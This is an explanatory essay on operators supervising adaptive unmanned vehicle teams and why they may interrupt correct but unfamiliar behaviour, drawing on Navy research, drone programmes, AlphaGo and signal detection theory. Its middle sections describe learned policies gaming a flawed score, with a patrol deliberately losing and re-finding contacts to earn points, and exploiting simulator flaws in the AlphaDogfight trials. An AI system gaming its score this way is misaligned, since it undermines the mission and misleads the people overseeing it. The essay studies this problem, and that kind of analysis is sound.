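# When operators interrupt correct but unfamiliar behaviour in unmanned teams

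## Supervising a team of unmanned vehicles that adapts

Military forces use unmanned aircraft, boats and ground vehicles to patrol, search and, increasingly, fight. One operator can supervise a team of them and step in if something looks wrong. This is harder when the software learns or changes its tactics as conditions change, because the team may do the right thing in a way the operator has never seen, and the operator may mistake it for a fault and stop it. Researchers led from a US Navy laboratory in San Diego described this problem in 2012 and 2013.

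In a hypothetical case, six unmanned boats guard the seaward approach to a port, with orders to detect any small craft coming in. For two hours they patrol parallel lanes, as they did in every rehearsal the operator watched. Then four of them each pick up a faint radar return, too weak to raise an alert by itself. Together the returns point to two skiffs approaching from the east, so the four boats leave their lanes and gather near the eastern edge, while the other two spread out to cover the rest. The operator sees strips of unsearched water growing on her map, suspects a navigation fault, and orders the four boats back. The skiffs then pass between two lanes undetected.

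It was reasonable for the operator to suspect a fault from what her screen showed. If the cause had been a bad compass, the same order would have saved the patrol.

Her job is an example of supervisory control, in which a person gives machines their goals, leaves them to carry out the task, watches the results and intervenes when necessary. Under manual remote control, by contrast, at least one person steers each vehicle. In *Trust in Sparse Supervisory Control*, Lange, Verbancsics and colleagues (2013) want to "invert the ratio" so that a few people control many vehicles, which is what "sparse" refers to in the title. They regard this as virtually the same as command and control, the military term for directing forces. An admiral, for example, directs a fleet without steering its ships. The commander sets the mission and answers for it, and in a small operation may also be the operator.

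For the content of the job, Lange and colleagues go to a 2002 article by R. F. Willard in the *Proceedings* of the US Naval Institute. Willard described a commander's control as "guiding the operation", and they take six tasks from him:

- Keep all decisions in line with the mission and with the commander's intent, a statement of purpose and desired end state that leaves the method to subordinates.
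- Assess constantly how the plan is going, using a picture of the situation that the whole force shares.
- Check progress against the plan's timeline.
- See that units follow procedure, both for efficiency and to avoid mistakes such as firing on friendly forces or harming bystanders.
- Respond when new information about the enemy differs significantly from what the planners expected.
- Reassign vehicles and other assets when some drop out or when priorities change.

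In the harbour case these tasks conflicted. The boats were responding to the enemy, while the operator was checking progress against the plan and saw them falling behind. An operator can see lost coverage on a map at a glance, but has to work out from movements alone whether a strange manoeuvre still serves the commander's intent.

### How the Navy researchers stated the problem

Lange and colleagues argued in 2013 that teams of unmanned vehicles will have to adapt, because designers cannot foresee every situation a vehicle will meet and opponents can exploit a vehicle that always does the same thing. The teams will have to keep adapting after deployment, since otherwise every significant change in the environment or the enemy would send them back to a laboratory. Operators will therefore see behaviour they have not seen before. Their trust depends partly on recognising whether behaviour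 is correct in its context, and they may not recognise the best action in a given situation. The paper concludes that an operator may misinterpret and interrupt "novel but correct behaviors".

They write that people field teams of autonomous vehicles "in order to get emergent behaviors", which are patterns of joint action that arise from the way the vehicles interact. Since surprising behaviour is much of the reason for using a team, they do not treat its novelty as a defect that better engineering should remove.

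A year earlier, in *Command and Control of Teams of Autonomous Systems*, Lange, Verbancsics and colleagues (2012) had described the same difficulty as telling "aberrant behaviors" from "optimal but quirky behaviors". Aberrant behaviour comes from a fault or works against the mission, and quirky behaviour can be mistaken for it. When the researchers watched a simulated patrol using tactics produced by a learning method, they needed a fair amount of observation to interpret the vehicles' actions, and they admit that the interpretation was essentially guesswork. They had set up the software and the test themselves and were under no pressure from an enemy. An operator at sea would usually know less about the software and have less time.

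Human crews adapt too, and commanders have supervised them for centuries. Lange and colleagues think crews are easier to read because they share a language and an education with their commanders. A captain who leaves her station has probably attended the same schools as the admiral watching her, and the admiral can often work out her reason from what he would have done in her place. He has no such starting point with a vehicle that runs on a neural network. Engineers can design a message format that both people and machines can read, so that an order arrives intact and a status report comes back, but the commander still has little chance of clearly understanding what the network does with the order. Lange and colleagues nonetheless set the same requirements for both kinds of team. The commander must be able to communicate intent, must trust that the team has understood it, and must be able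 to recognise decisions that depart from it.

The comparison is plausible, though it probably makes human crews look too good, since commanders misread them too. The 2013 paper reports no trial in which operators watched an adaptive team and chose whether to stop it, so the prediction rests on reasoning and on studies of other kinds of automation. The nearest of these is a 1984 study by Leli and Filskov on psychological diagnosis. Automated diagnostic systems working alone were consistently more accurate than clinicians, and accuracy fell when clinicians applied the systems' output themselves. Diagnosis at a desk is very different from a patrol under threat, but the study makes it credible that human involvement can reduce a machine's performance.

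### Correct behaviour and the two errors

An interruption is any operator action that stops, overrides or redirects what the team is doing. The team's behaviour is either correct or aberrant, and the operator either interrupts it or lets it continue, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Operator lets it continue | Operator interrupts it |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct behaviour** | The team carries on with a sound action | Mistaken interruption |
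| **Aberrant behaviour** | Missed fault | The operator stops a fault |

The two errors trade off against each other. An operator who recalls the boats at every oddity will miss few visible faults but lose most of the team's good ideas, and one who never recalls them will do the reverse. Earlier research on automation had identified two well-known causes of missed faults: complacency, where operators fail to notice a malfunction, and automation bias, where they follow a machine's recommendations blindly or wait for it to prompt them before they act. In the 2012 chapter, Lange and colleagues add that operators who know strange behaviour can be optimal may start to excuse strange behaviour in general. Warning operators against mistaken interruptions could therefore lead them to miss faults.

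Missed faults are also easier to discover than mistaken interruptions, because they tend to end in a collision or a lost vehicle. A mistaken interruption stops the behaviour that would have proved the operator wrong. In the harbour case, she would believe she had dealt with a navigation problem unless somebody replayed the radar logs.

The 2012 chapter requires the commander to recognise behaviour as aligned with the mission, the commander's intent and the applicable procedures. Behaviour is therefore correct if it meets all three conditions, whether or not it looks familiar. The software's own score cannot settle whether it does. A boat that intercepts more skiffs by cutting through a swimming area violates the procedures. A boat that chases a skiff far out to sea when the commander wanted the port kept closed may also intercept more skiffs, but it goes against the commander's intent.

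Real software has produced cases that are harder to judge. In tests that Lange and colleagues describe, controllers that had learned only from a performance score did very well on it, partly by driving backwards and by slamming the controls rapidly left and right. The chapter sensibly puts "improper" in quotation marks when describing these quirks. Driving backwards may be correct, however absurd it looks, if the sensors work equally well in that direction and no rule forbids it. Slamming the controls could wear out the steering gear, which would matter to a commander but which the score might not measure.

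Familiar behaviour can also be wrong. If the boats had kept to their lanes while the skiffs came through, that would have been a mistake, but nothing on the screen would have looked amiss. The result does not determine whether behaviour was correct. Leaving the lanes would still have been correct if the radar returns had turned out to be driftwood, provided that the returns justified it at the time. Sometimes the commander's intent is too vague on the disputed point for the facts to settle which behaviour was correct. Then only the commander can say, possibly after the event.

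### Collaborative Combat Aircraft at the end of 2026

These questions apply to the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, which is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. In June 2026 the service ordered two designs into production, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, and it aims to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. Each design has since fired a missile at a digital target, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). Neither is in operational service. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that the current goal is to have them in service by the end of the decade. He also reports that the number of drones per pilot is undecided, and that past suggestions have ranged from three to eight.

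The programme plans for supervisory control in almost the sense of the 2013 paper. The U.S. Air Force briefing *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* describes the jets as "not flown" but "battle managed" in teams, through "intent-based commands and monitoring". Flights so far have been more modest. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" to a single YFQ-44A, whose software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Several CCAs then flew in formation for the first time, using Shield AI's Hivemind software, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that, in a training exercise with a different drone, the XQ-58A, two fighter pilots each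 controlled two aircraft.

Public accounts of the flights do not describe these aircraft learning in the air. The software reacts to conditions, and engineers change it between flights. *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (Air & Space Forces Association, 2026) records a February 2026 panel at which Colonel Timothy Helfrich distinguished flight autonomy, the safety-critical software that keeps the aircraft flying, from mission autonomy, which supplies the tactics a pilot would otherwise bring. The Air Force buys mission autonomy separately so that it can update or replace the software quickly. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose unit works out how to use the aircraft, hopes pilots will be able to report what they disliked and find a corrected version loaded the next morning, though he thought that was "a little ways off".

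Replacing the software can be faster still. The day before the panel, a YFQ-44A switched from Shield AI's mission autonomy to Anduril's own package without landing. Anduril reported that its package flew the same test points, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*. Packages that fly the same test points may still make different choices in a fight, and Jensen told the panel that the packages are not equal. For the pilot in charge, new software can have much the same effect as learning, because the aircraft may do something today that it would not have done yesterday. Brigadier General David Epperson expected mission autonomy to change "quite a bit" before fielding. He said "We're not there yet" when asked how pilots would train to keep up.

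The pilot now sends commands from a tablet and receives messages that help him check whether the aircraft is doing what he commanded. That works well for an order to hold a block of airspace. But an order that states only a purpose can be carried out in many ways, and he may not be able to tell from the same check whether an unusual one is acceptable. He also has reason to be wary. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) reports that a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff in April 2026 and that investigators traced the loss to an autopilot miscalculation.

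Both designs are due to fly in the Emerald Flag exercise in December 2026. The Air Force told DefenseScoop that it would release only "limited details" afterwards, so outsiders may never hear about it if a pilot there calls off a correct manoeuvre.

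## Why adaptive teams do correct things their operators do not expect

Unfamiliar behaviour can come from how developers train the software, how the vehicles react to one another, and what changes after the team deploys. All three could have contributed when the four boats left their lanes. None of them involves a malfunction, but the resulting behaviour can still be incorrect.

### Training against a score

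A designer can script a patrol by writing down what each vehicle should do in each situation, or train one by supplying a simulated task and a score, such as the number of intruders that get through. In training, a search procedure tries many policies, which are rules that map what a vehicle senses to what it does. It keeps the policies that score well, varies them and tries again. The designer never describes the manoeuvres. The result is often an artificial neural network, which stores its policy as a long list of connection strengths that nobody can read the tactics from.

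Lange and colleagues used a search method called multiagent HyperNEAT for the simulated patrol that they found so hard to interpret. (HyperNEAT is short for Hypercube-based NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies.) The multiagent version treats the whole team as a single pattern. D'Ambrosio and Stanley (2013), in *Scalable Multiagent Learning Through Indirect Encoding Of Policy Geometry*, start from the idea that a vehicle's place in the team tends to dictate its role, as a player's position does in sport. In outline, the method works like this:

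1. The designer sets out the team in a layout, for example seven vehicles in a row, so that each vehicle has a position.
2. A small network, the generator, takes a vehicle's position and computes the connection strengths of a second network, which will steer that vehicle. Neighbours tend to get similar policies, so they share skills, while vehicles further apart can differ more.
3. All the vehicles carry out the simulated mission together, and the team gets one score.
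4. The search keeps the generators whose teams scored best, makes small random changes to them and runs the mission again.
5. To enlarge the team, the designer marks new positions in the layout. The same generator produces policies for them without further training.

The researchers compared the learned patrol with a scripted one that searched in parallel. Both guarded a square area against threats that appeared along its edges. The learned patrol had trained only on the first of three tests and did not learn further during the other two. The results are the average number of threats missed over 100 runs.

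| Test | Vehicles | Threats come from | Missed by learned patrol | Missed by scripted patrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training task | 7 | All four sides | 2.47 | 2.37 |
| Concentrated attack | 7 | Two of the four sides | 3.94 | 7.98 |
| Larger team | 11 | All four sides | 0 | 2.32 |

The learned and scripted patrols did not differ statistically on the training task. When threats came from two sides, the scripted patrol missed more than three times as many as before, and the learned patrol missed about half as many as the scripted one. With four extra vehicles, the learned patrol missed none, while the scripted patrol hardly improved.

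This does not show that learning beats scripting in general. The script was simple, and a designer who had thought of a two-sided attack could have written a better one. But the designer has to anticipate the situation. In an example from Lange and colleagues, a script that assumes pirates attack one at a time does worse when several attack at once.

An operator rehearsing with the learned patrol on the training task would have seen it do no better than the script, so she would have had little reason to tolerate its odd movements. The patrol outperformed the script only when conditions changed, and its manoeuvres would then have been new to her.

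In *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution For Simulated And Real-World Deployment Of Multi-Robot Marine Autonomy* (2026), four simulated marine vehicles learned to rescue swimmers. They rescued about 7 out of 20 at first and averaged 17 after training, about as many as a baseline behaviour. A team of eight started below the baseline and learned to rescue all 40 of its swimmers after 10,000 simulated missions. Two teams can rescue the same number of swimmers in very different ways, so an operator who knows only the scores cannot tell whether the learned team will move like the one she is used to.

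Developers also have an incentive to prescribe less of a team's behaviour. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained racing drones against each other and rewarded them only for winning, whereas the more common approach is to train each drone alone and reward it for progress along the racing line. The drones rewarded only for winning did better in simulation and in real flight, especially on courses with obstacles, and they learned to overtake and block without any reward for doing so. If results like this hold for other tasks, developers who want the best performance will specify little about how to achieve it, and operators will have less information for predicting what a team will do.

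### Interaction among vehicles

A team can also surprise its operator without having learned anything. Lange and colleagues expect emergent behaviour from any team whose vehicles interact and cooperate, even if all its rules are fixed. Each vehicle acts on its own rules and on what it senses, including the other vehicles, and together they produce a pattern that no single rule describes.

Suppose each boat in the harbour case follows three rules. It keeps to its lane by default. If it has a faint radar return that agrees with returns from at least two other boats, it heads for the spot where the returns meet. If its neighbours have left, it widens its own lane to cover some of theirs. These rules lead four boats to gather in the east and two to spread out behind them, though none of them is about the eastern edge or leaving strips of water unsearched. Even if the operator knew all three rules,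 she could not have predicted this without knowing which boats had a faint return, and her map did not show that.

The behaviour of larger teams is harder to predict. Six boats form 15 pairs in which each boat can influence the other, and eleven boats form 55. Researchers now use software to find out what patterns a group of robots can produce. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) describes an automated search that found gathering, dispersing and cyclic pursuit, in which robots follow one another in a ring. All three patterns worked on real robots. The need for such a search suggests that people cannot easily predict these patterns from the robots' rules.

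Emergent behaviour need not be surprising, though. Anyone who has watched a motor race would recognise overtaking and blocking. The simulated drones in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also learned recognisable tactics, such as coordinating their attempts to catch a target and recovering when an attempt failed. These are recent examples of tactics that developers did not program, but they don't show that the developers were surprised. Novelty also depends on the observer, so a fighter pilot might immediately recognise a pincer movement that puzzles the engineer who trained the team.

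### Changes after deployment

At sea, the team may meet bad weather, lose a vehicle or face an enemy who has changed tactics. A fixed policy may then respond in a way nobody has rehearsed, as the learned patrol did against the two-sided attack. The policy itself may also change, because the vehicles keep learning or because engineers load new software, as they do between flights of the Air Force's uncrewed jets.

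An operator's experience is more useful when the team's policy is fixed than when it has changed, though her map may look the same in both cases. With a fixed policy, she could in principle have rehearsed the same situation and seen the same response, but after a change even a perfect memory of the rehearsals may mislead her. The policy may start to change before the mission begins. Lange and colleagues expect vehicles to adapt rapidly while they train with their operators, so the team may behave differently at the end of training than it did at the start.

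Tests of teams in unfamiliar conditions still differ greatly from a harbour patrol. *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (2026) studies robots facing surroundings, partners and team sizes they did not meet in training. The researchers ran a pursuit task on small drones and on four-legged robots. The drones flew in an arena of 3.6 by 5 metres, where twelve cameras tracked their positions 120 times a second. Boats at sea would have to act on poorer information, so an operator who saw an odd movement would also have to consider whether a boat had misjudged where the others were.

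### AlphaGo's strange moves

Some of the best-documented cases of strange behaviour involve a single program rather than a team. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. AlphaGo had first learned from the games of human experts, then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and training strengthened the strategies that won.

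Professional commentators at first thought AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win, DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond*. The professional player Fan Hui said the move went against all conventional teaching, according to Google Arts & Culture. After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000.

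That figure measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was. Google gave the same odds for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which turned that game in his favour. AlphaGo answered it badly and then played a series of very bad moves from move 87 to move 101. A spectator who had learned from move 37 to look for hidden depth in AlphaGo's play would have found none in those moves.

The commentators also judged AlphaGo by the size of its lead, but it was designed to maximise its chance of winning by any margin. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by one and a half points over an 80% chance of winning by 20. A move that gave away points to make a win more likely therefore looked like a blunder to them. The harbour operator made a similar inference when she judged the patrol by how much water it was covering.

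### How a learner exploits a flawed score

A policy can score well without doing what the designer wants. Suppose a harbour patrol is meant to find as many skiffs as possible, and the designer awards one point for each new radar contact. A sensible policy finds all ten skiffs, keeps them in view and earns 10 points. Another policy finds only six, but its boats weave in and out of radar range, losing each skiff twice and picking it up again, which makes three contacts per skiff and earns 18 points. Training keeps the second policy, and further rounds may produce even more weaving.

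The software does what the search selected it to do, so it has not broken down. The weaving is still aberrant because it works against the mission. An operator who saw strange manoeuvres and a rising count of contacts might conclude that the team had found something clever.

Engineers can program out quirks such as driving backwards or slamming the controls, but Lange and colleagues point out that they must know every improper behaviour in advance. For example, the designer of the harbour score could stop awarding points for repeat contacts, but only after realising that a boat might lose track of a skiff on purpose. Lange and colleagues' alternative is FALCONET, a training method that begins with human demonstrations.

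More detailed scoring does not necessarily prevent unexpected behaviour. In a simulated dogfight, the learner receives its true score only at the end, so it has little guidance along the way. Developers can add smaller rewards for moves that experts consider good, a practice known as reward shaping. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, warn that these extra rewards often encourage behaviour that nobody intended, and that they make the best policy harder to find because the developer has already specified part of the answer. They preferred to start the learner on easy tasks and gradually make them harder. This avoids the errors in shaped rewards, but it also leaves the learner freer to arrive at tactics that no pilot has used.

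A learner can exploit a flaw in the simulator in the same way. In the swarm research, a simpler search that did not account for the differences between simulated and real robots also found two other patterns, milling about and following walls. Neither could be made to work on the real robots.

### Head-on attacks in the AlphaDogfight trials

In the AlphaDogfight trials, it was hard to tell whether a tactic was good or only exploited a flaw in the scoring or the simulator. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, invited eight teams to build programs that could fight in a simulated F-16. In the August 2020 final, a program from the small company Heron Systems beat the other seven programs and then an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) gives the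 score against him as 5–0.

Heron's program would turn straight towards its opponent, fire, and veer away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that it had 213 kills and 16 losses against other programs. Pilots in training must stay at least 500 feet apart and may not take gunshots at angles of more than 135 degrees, which rules out firing nose to nose. Aviation Week's *DARPA*, an article about the final, reports that the simulation did not enforce either limit and that both aircraft routinely broke them.

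The head-on attack would therefore be incorrect on a training range, no matter how many fights it won. The training limits would not apply in real combat. Banger thought his training had given him habits the program could exploit, and he told Aviation Week that he would "love" an autonomous aircraft to take such a shot at an enemy. But the limits also reflect a real danger, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris and wreck his own engine.

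The attack may also have depended on how the simulation worked. Each program knew the exact position and movement of both aircraft. A cone one degree wide and 3,000 feet long stood in for the gun, and an aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside it. Heron's lead developer said his program won many of its fights with Lockheed Martin's because it kept its opponent in the cone for fractions of a second longer when the two met nose to nose. A tactic that relies on such small margins might not work with real sensors and a real gun.

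Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, saw "some peculiar behaviors" in the fights. He said the software could have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that gave it an advantage, according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020). If so, five straight wins over an expert pilot would be poor evidence that the head-on attack was a sound tactic for a real aircraft.

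## How an operator decides whether unfamiliar behaviour is a fault

An operator who sees a strange manoeuvre, such as four boats leaving their lanes, rarely has proof of a fault, and the manoeuvre could be a sound decision. Statisticians and psychologists developed signal detection theory in the early 1950s to describe decisions of this kind. The theory separates how well people can tell two situations apart from how readily they act. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who check AI systems for errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a person collects evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in.

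### Evidence, sensitivity and threshold

Suppose the operator rated every unfamiliar episode by how wrong it looked. Faults would get higher ratings on average than correct manoeuvres, but the ratings would overlap, because some faults look harmless and some correct manoeuvres look wrong. She has to choose a threshold and interrupt whatever rates above it. Her hit rate is the share of faults she stops, and her false-alarm rate is the share of correct manoeuvres she stops.

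Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average rating of faults and the average rating of correct episodes, in standard deviations. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves with the same spread, her two rates are enough to work out her sensitivity and her threshold:

- d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- threshold = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A threshold of zero lies halfway between the two averages. A negative threshold means the operator interrupts more readily.

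*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives the example of two people trying to recognise faces they saw earlier. One says yes to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones. The other says yes to 98% of the old faces and 50% of the new ones. The first gets more answers right, 84% against 74%, but both have a d′ of about 2. This means they remember the faces equally well, and the second says yes more readily.

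Similarly, an operator who stops nearly every fault and half of all correct manoeuvres may understand the team as well as a colleague who stops far fewer of both. Teaching the first operator more about the team's tactics might not change her behaviour, but clearer instructions about when to interrupt could.

A trial can reveal this difference only if it includes both kinds of episode. Wixted points out that someone who claims to recognise every face scores 100% on a test that contains only faces she has seen before, even if she remembers none of them. An operator who stopped everything would look just as good in a trial where every strange episode was a fault. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test of people who check AI-assisted work rewards suspicion if it counts only the errors they catch, and recommends placing true but surprising statements beside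 the errors. For an adaptive team, that would mean including correct manoeuvres that look wrong.

### When to interrupt

The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the behaviour is a fault, given everything the operator has seen. Let C_false be the cost of a mistaken interruption and C_miss the cost of a missed fault. If she interrupts, she is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If she lets the team continue, the expected cost is p × C_miss. She should therefore interrupt when

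p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If missing a fault is nine times as bad as interrupting correct behaviour, the operator should interrupt whenever the probability of a fault is above 10%. She should therefore stop a manoeuvre that she thinks is 85% likely to be correct. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a similar example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate.

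The rule only works if both losses are measured from the same baseline. Elkan found inconsistent baselines in the cost table that came with a well-known set of German loan data. The table listed a cost for turning away a good customer and none for turning away a bad one, although the bank's cash position is the same in both cases. An operator could make a similar mistake by counting all the damage from a faulty boat as the loss from missing the fault. Stopping the boat still leaves a gap in the patrol, so she should count only the damage that stopping it would have prevented. A justified interruption then counts as zero loss, because it is the better of the two available actions.

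### A worked example

Imagine 1,000 unfamiliar episodes, of which 50 are faults. The operator stops 80% of the faults and 30% of the correct episodes.

| | Operator lets it continue | Operator interrupts it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct behaviour** | 665 | 285 | 950 |
| **Fault** | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| **Total** | 675 | 325 | 1,000 |

Of her 325 interruptions, 285 (88%) are mistaken, even though she is far better than chance at telling faults from correct behaviour, with a d′ of about 1.4. Her mistaken interruptions outnumber the justified ones because there are 19 correct episodes for every fault. Car makers have the same problem with collision warnings. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* explains that collisions are so rare that most alarms will be false, even in a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate.

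If a mistaken interruption carries a penalty of 1, a missed fault a penalty of c and a justified interruption no penalty, the operator's total penalty is 285 + 10c. Without an operator, all 50 faults would continue and the total would be 50c, so having her reduces the penalty only if c exceeds about 7.1. The commander could also tell her to stop every unfamiliar episode. The total would then be 950 regardless of c, which is the lowest of the three once c exceeds 66.5.

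| Cost of a missed fault (c) | No operator | This operator | Stop everything unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 250 | 335 | 950 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 485 | 950 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 1,285 | 950 |

When c is 20, the operator makes about seven mistaken interruptions for every justified one and still halves the total loss. An operator with sound judgement can therefore make many mistaken interruptions, and a commander who knew only that 88% of her interruptions were mistaken might replace her.

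She may still be interrupting too often. If c is 10, her total loss is 385, compared with 500 with no operator. If the bell-curve assumption holds, someone with the same sensitivity could reduce the loss to about 326 by stopping only 58% of faults and 12% of correct episodes. About 80% of their interruptions would still be mistaken.

Improving the operator's sensitivity would help more than choosing a better threshold. With a d′ of 2, she could still stop 80% of faults while interrupting only 12% of correct episodes, which would reduce her mistaken interruptions from 285 to about 117.

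The example treats every mistaken interruption as equally harmful. But recalling the boats on a quiet night may waste some fuel, while recalling them during an attack may let the skiffs through. The operator often can't tell whether an attack is under way, because her map doesn't show the skiffs.

### Why faults and correct behaviour look alike

Operators judge a team against a mental model, a working picture of what the team can do and how it will act. Research on robots often defines an error as a mismatch between the robot's actions and the user's mental model. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Signal or 'Noise'*, a study of a coffee-making robot that served 49 people in a university hallway over about three weeks. Two of the three behaviours that some users mistook for errors were part of the robot's design.

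The definition suits a study of how people react, but an operator who adopted it would count every surprise as a fault. Surprise is evidence of a fault only if faults surprise her more often than correct behaviour does. In a scripted patrol, faults usually do surprise her more often, because boats that are working correctly stay in their lanes. An adaptive team surprises her both when it is faulty and when it is working correctly, so surprise is weaker evidence of a fault. An operator who moves from scripted boats to adaptive ones may keep relying on surprise as much as she did before.

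An operator can judge unfamiliar behaviour better if she knows what particular faults look like. A broken compass normally affects one boat. Four compasses are very unlikely to fail together and send all four boats to the same place, so the gathering in the harbour case was evidence against the compass fault the operator suspected. It was weaker evidence against a shared software error or a false satellite signal, either of which could move four boats at once.

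Gaube and colleagues list three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information is available, the person notices it, and she interprets it correctly. The harbour operator did not have the radar returns, so the first condition was not met, and she could not have seen why the boats had moved, however skilled or attentive she was. Information can also arrive too late or be split across several screens.

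Workload mainly affects what an operator notices. Someone watching six boats and answering the radio may see that one boat has left its lane but miss that three others have turned towards the same point. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) warns against planning around a "tireless reviewer" when assigning people to check AI reasoning. Experience also matters. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices relied on obvious signs such as a robot standing still, while experts gave the robot more time.

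### Blame, expectations and lost trust

The cost rule weighs harm to the mission, but an operator also faces personal consequences. An inquiry is more likely to blame her for a missed fault than for a mistaken interruption, because a missed fault is easier to discover. Suppose a missed fault harms the mission ten times as much as a mistaken interruption. She should then interrupt when the probability of a fault is above 9%. If she expects a missed fault to harm her personally thirty times as much as a mistaken interruption, she will interrupt at about 3%. Even if she judges the evidence perfectly, she will stop too many correct manoeuvres. A commander who wants fewer of these interruptions would have to change what she expects to be blamed for.

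Overseers may also become less tolerant when work is hard to check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines this using language models, not people, as overseers. It argues that a longer record of how a recommendation was reached gives the overseer more to verify, and that an overseer who finds no evidence for a step tends to reject the work. The harbour operator made much the same inference when her map showed no reason for the boats to leave. People may not respond to long records as language models do.

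A team's past performance also changes the threshold, though perhaps in an unexpected direction. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each watched 64 attempts and could push the arm towards a different hole. Without corrections, the competent version would have succeeded in 75% of attempts and the incompetent version in 25%.

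| | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts that people corrected anyway | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Failures that people did not correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |

The researchers had predicted the opposite, because they expected people to distrust the incompetent robot. They suggest that people held the competent robot to a high standard and stepped in at the first sign of trouble, but were more lenient with the incompetent one. The group averages imply a d′ of 3.2 for the competent robot and 3.3 for the incompetent one, so people told success from failure about equally well in both cases but had different thresholds for stopping the robot. By the cost rule, they should have needed less evidence to stop the one that usually failed.

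If this carries over to adaptive teams, a long run of good patrols could make an operator quicker to stop the first strange one. But the study's task used coloured shapes and was very different from supervising a harbour patrol. Participants knew which hole was right, and each of the six conditions had only ten people.

Studies of automated aids, which give a person advice, more often find that visible errors reduce users' trust in the aid. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) report in *The role of trust in automation reliance* that people who had seen an aid make mistakes came to distrust even reliable aids. In another pair of experiments, people searched for targets with an aid that failed either on easy searches or only on hard ones. Failures on easy searches reduced trust more, apparently because people reasoned that an aid that failed on easy searches would be no use on hard ones.

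That reasoning is sensible for a human assistant but risky for software, which may be poor at tasks people find easy and excellent at tasks they find hard. It is even riskier when what looks like an error is correct, as when AlphaGo gave away points to secure a win. An operator who sees something similar may trust the team less and interrupt the next strange manoeuvre sooner. Interrupting also prevents her from finding out that the team was right, so her trust may not recover.

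Good performance may not quickly restore lost trust. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had people supervise a simulated system with an aid that identified faults and helped to manage them. The aid's failures affected trust more than its correct recommendations did. But people who trust automation less do not always interrupt it more, as the robot-arm study shows. The difference may be that people given advice by an aid have to accept or reject it, whereas someone watching a robot arm can wait to see where it goes.

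### Bainbridge's impossible task

So far the operator has been able to improve her judgement with better information, more attention or fairer incentives. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that part of the job may be impossible however good these are. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, was writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument runs as follows:

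1. Designers install automatic control because it can do the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working.
2. To check it in a complex process, the operator has to know what the correct behaviour would be, which takes special training or special displays.
3. If designers can specify the decisions fully, a computer makes them faster than a person, takes more factors into account and applies more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that it is following its rules.
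4. She can only judge more generally whether its decisions look acceptable.
5. But if designers chose the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, she has no reliable standard for what is acceptable.

Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

The third step applies at least as strongly to a learned policy as to the plants she had in mind. A plant engineer could in principle look up the rule the computer was following and work through it afterwards. A neural network has no such list of rules, and an operator watching the boats has even less chance of reconstructing the decision while they are moving.

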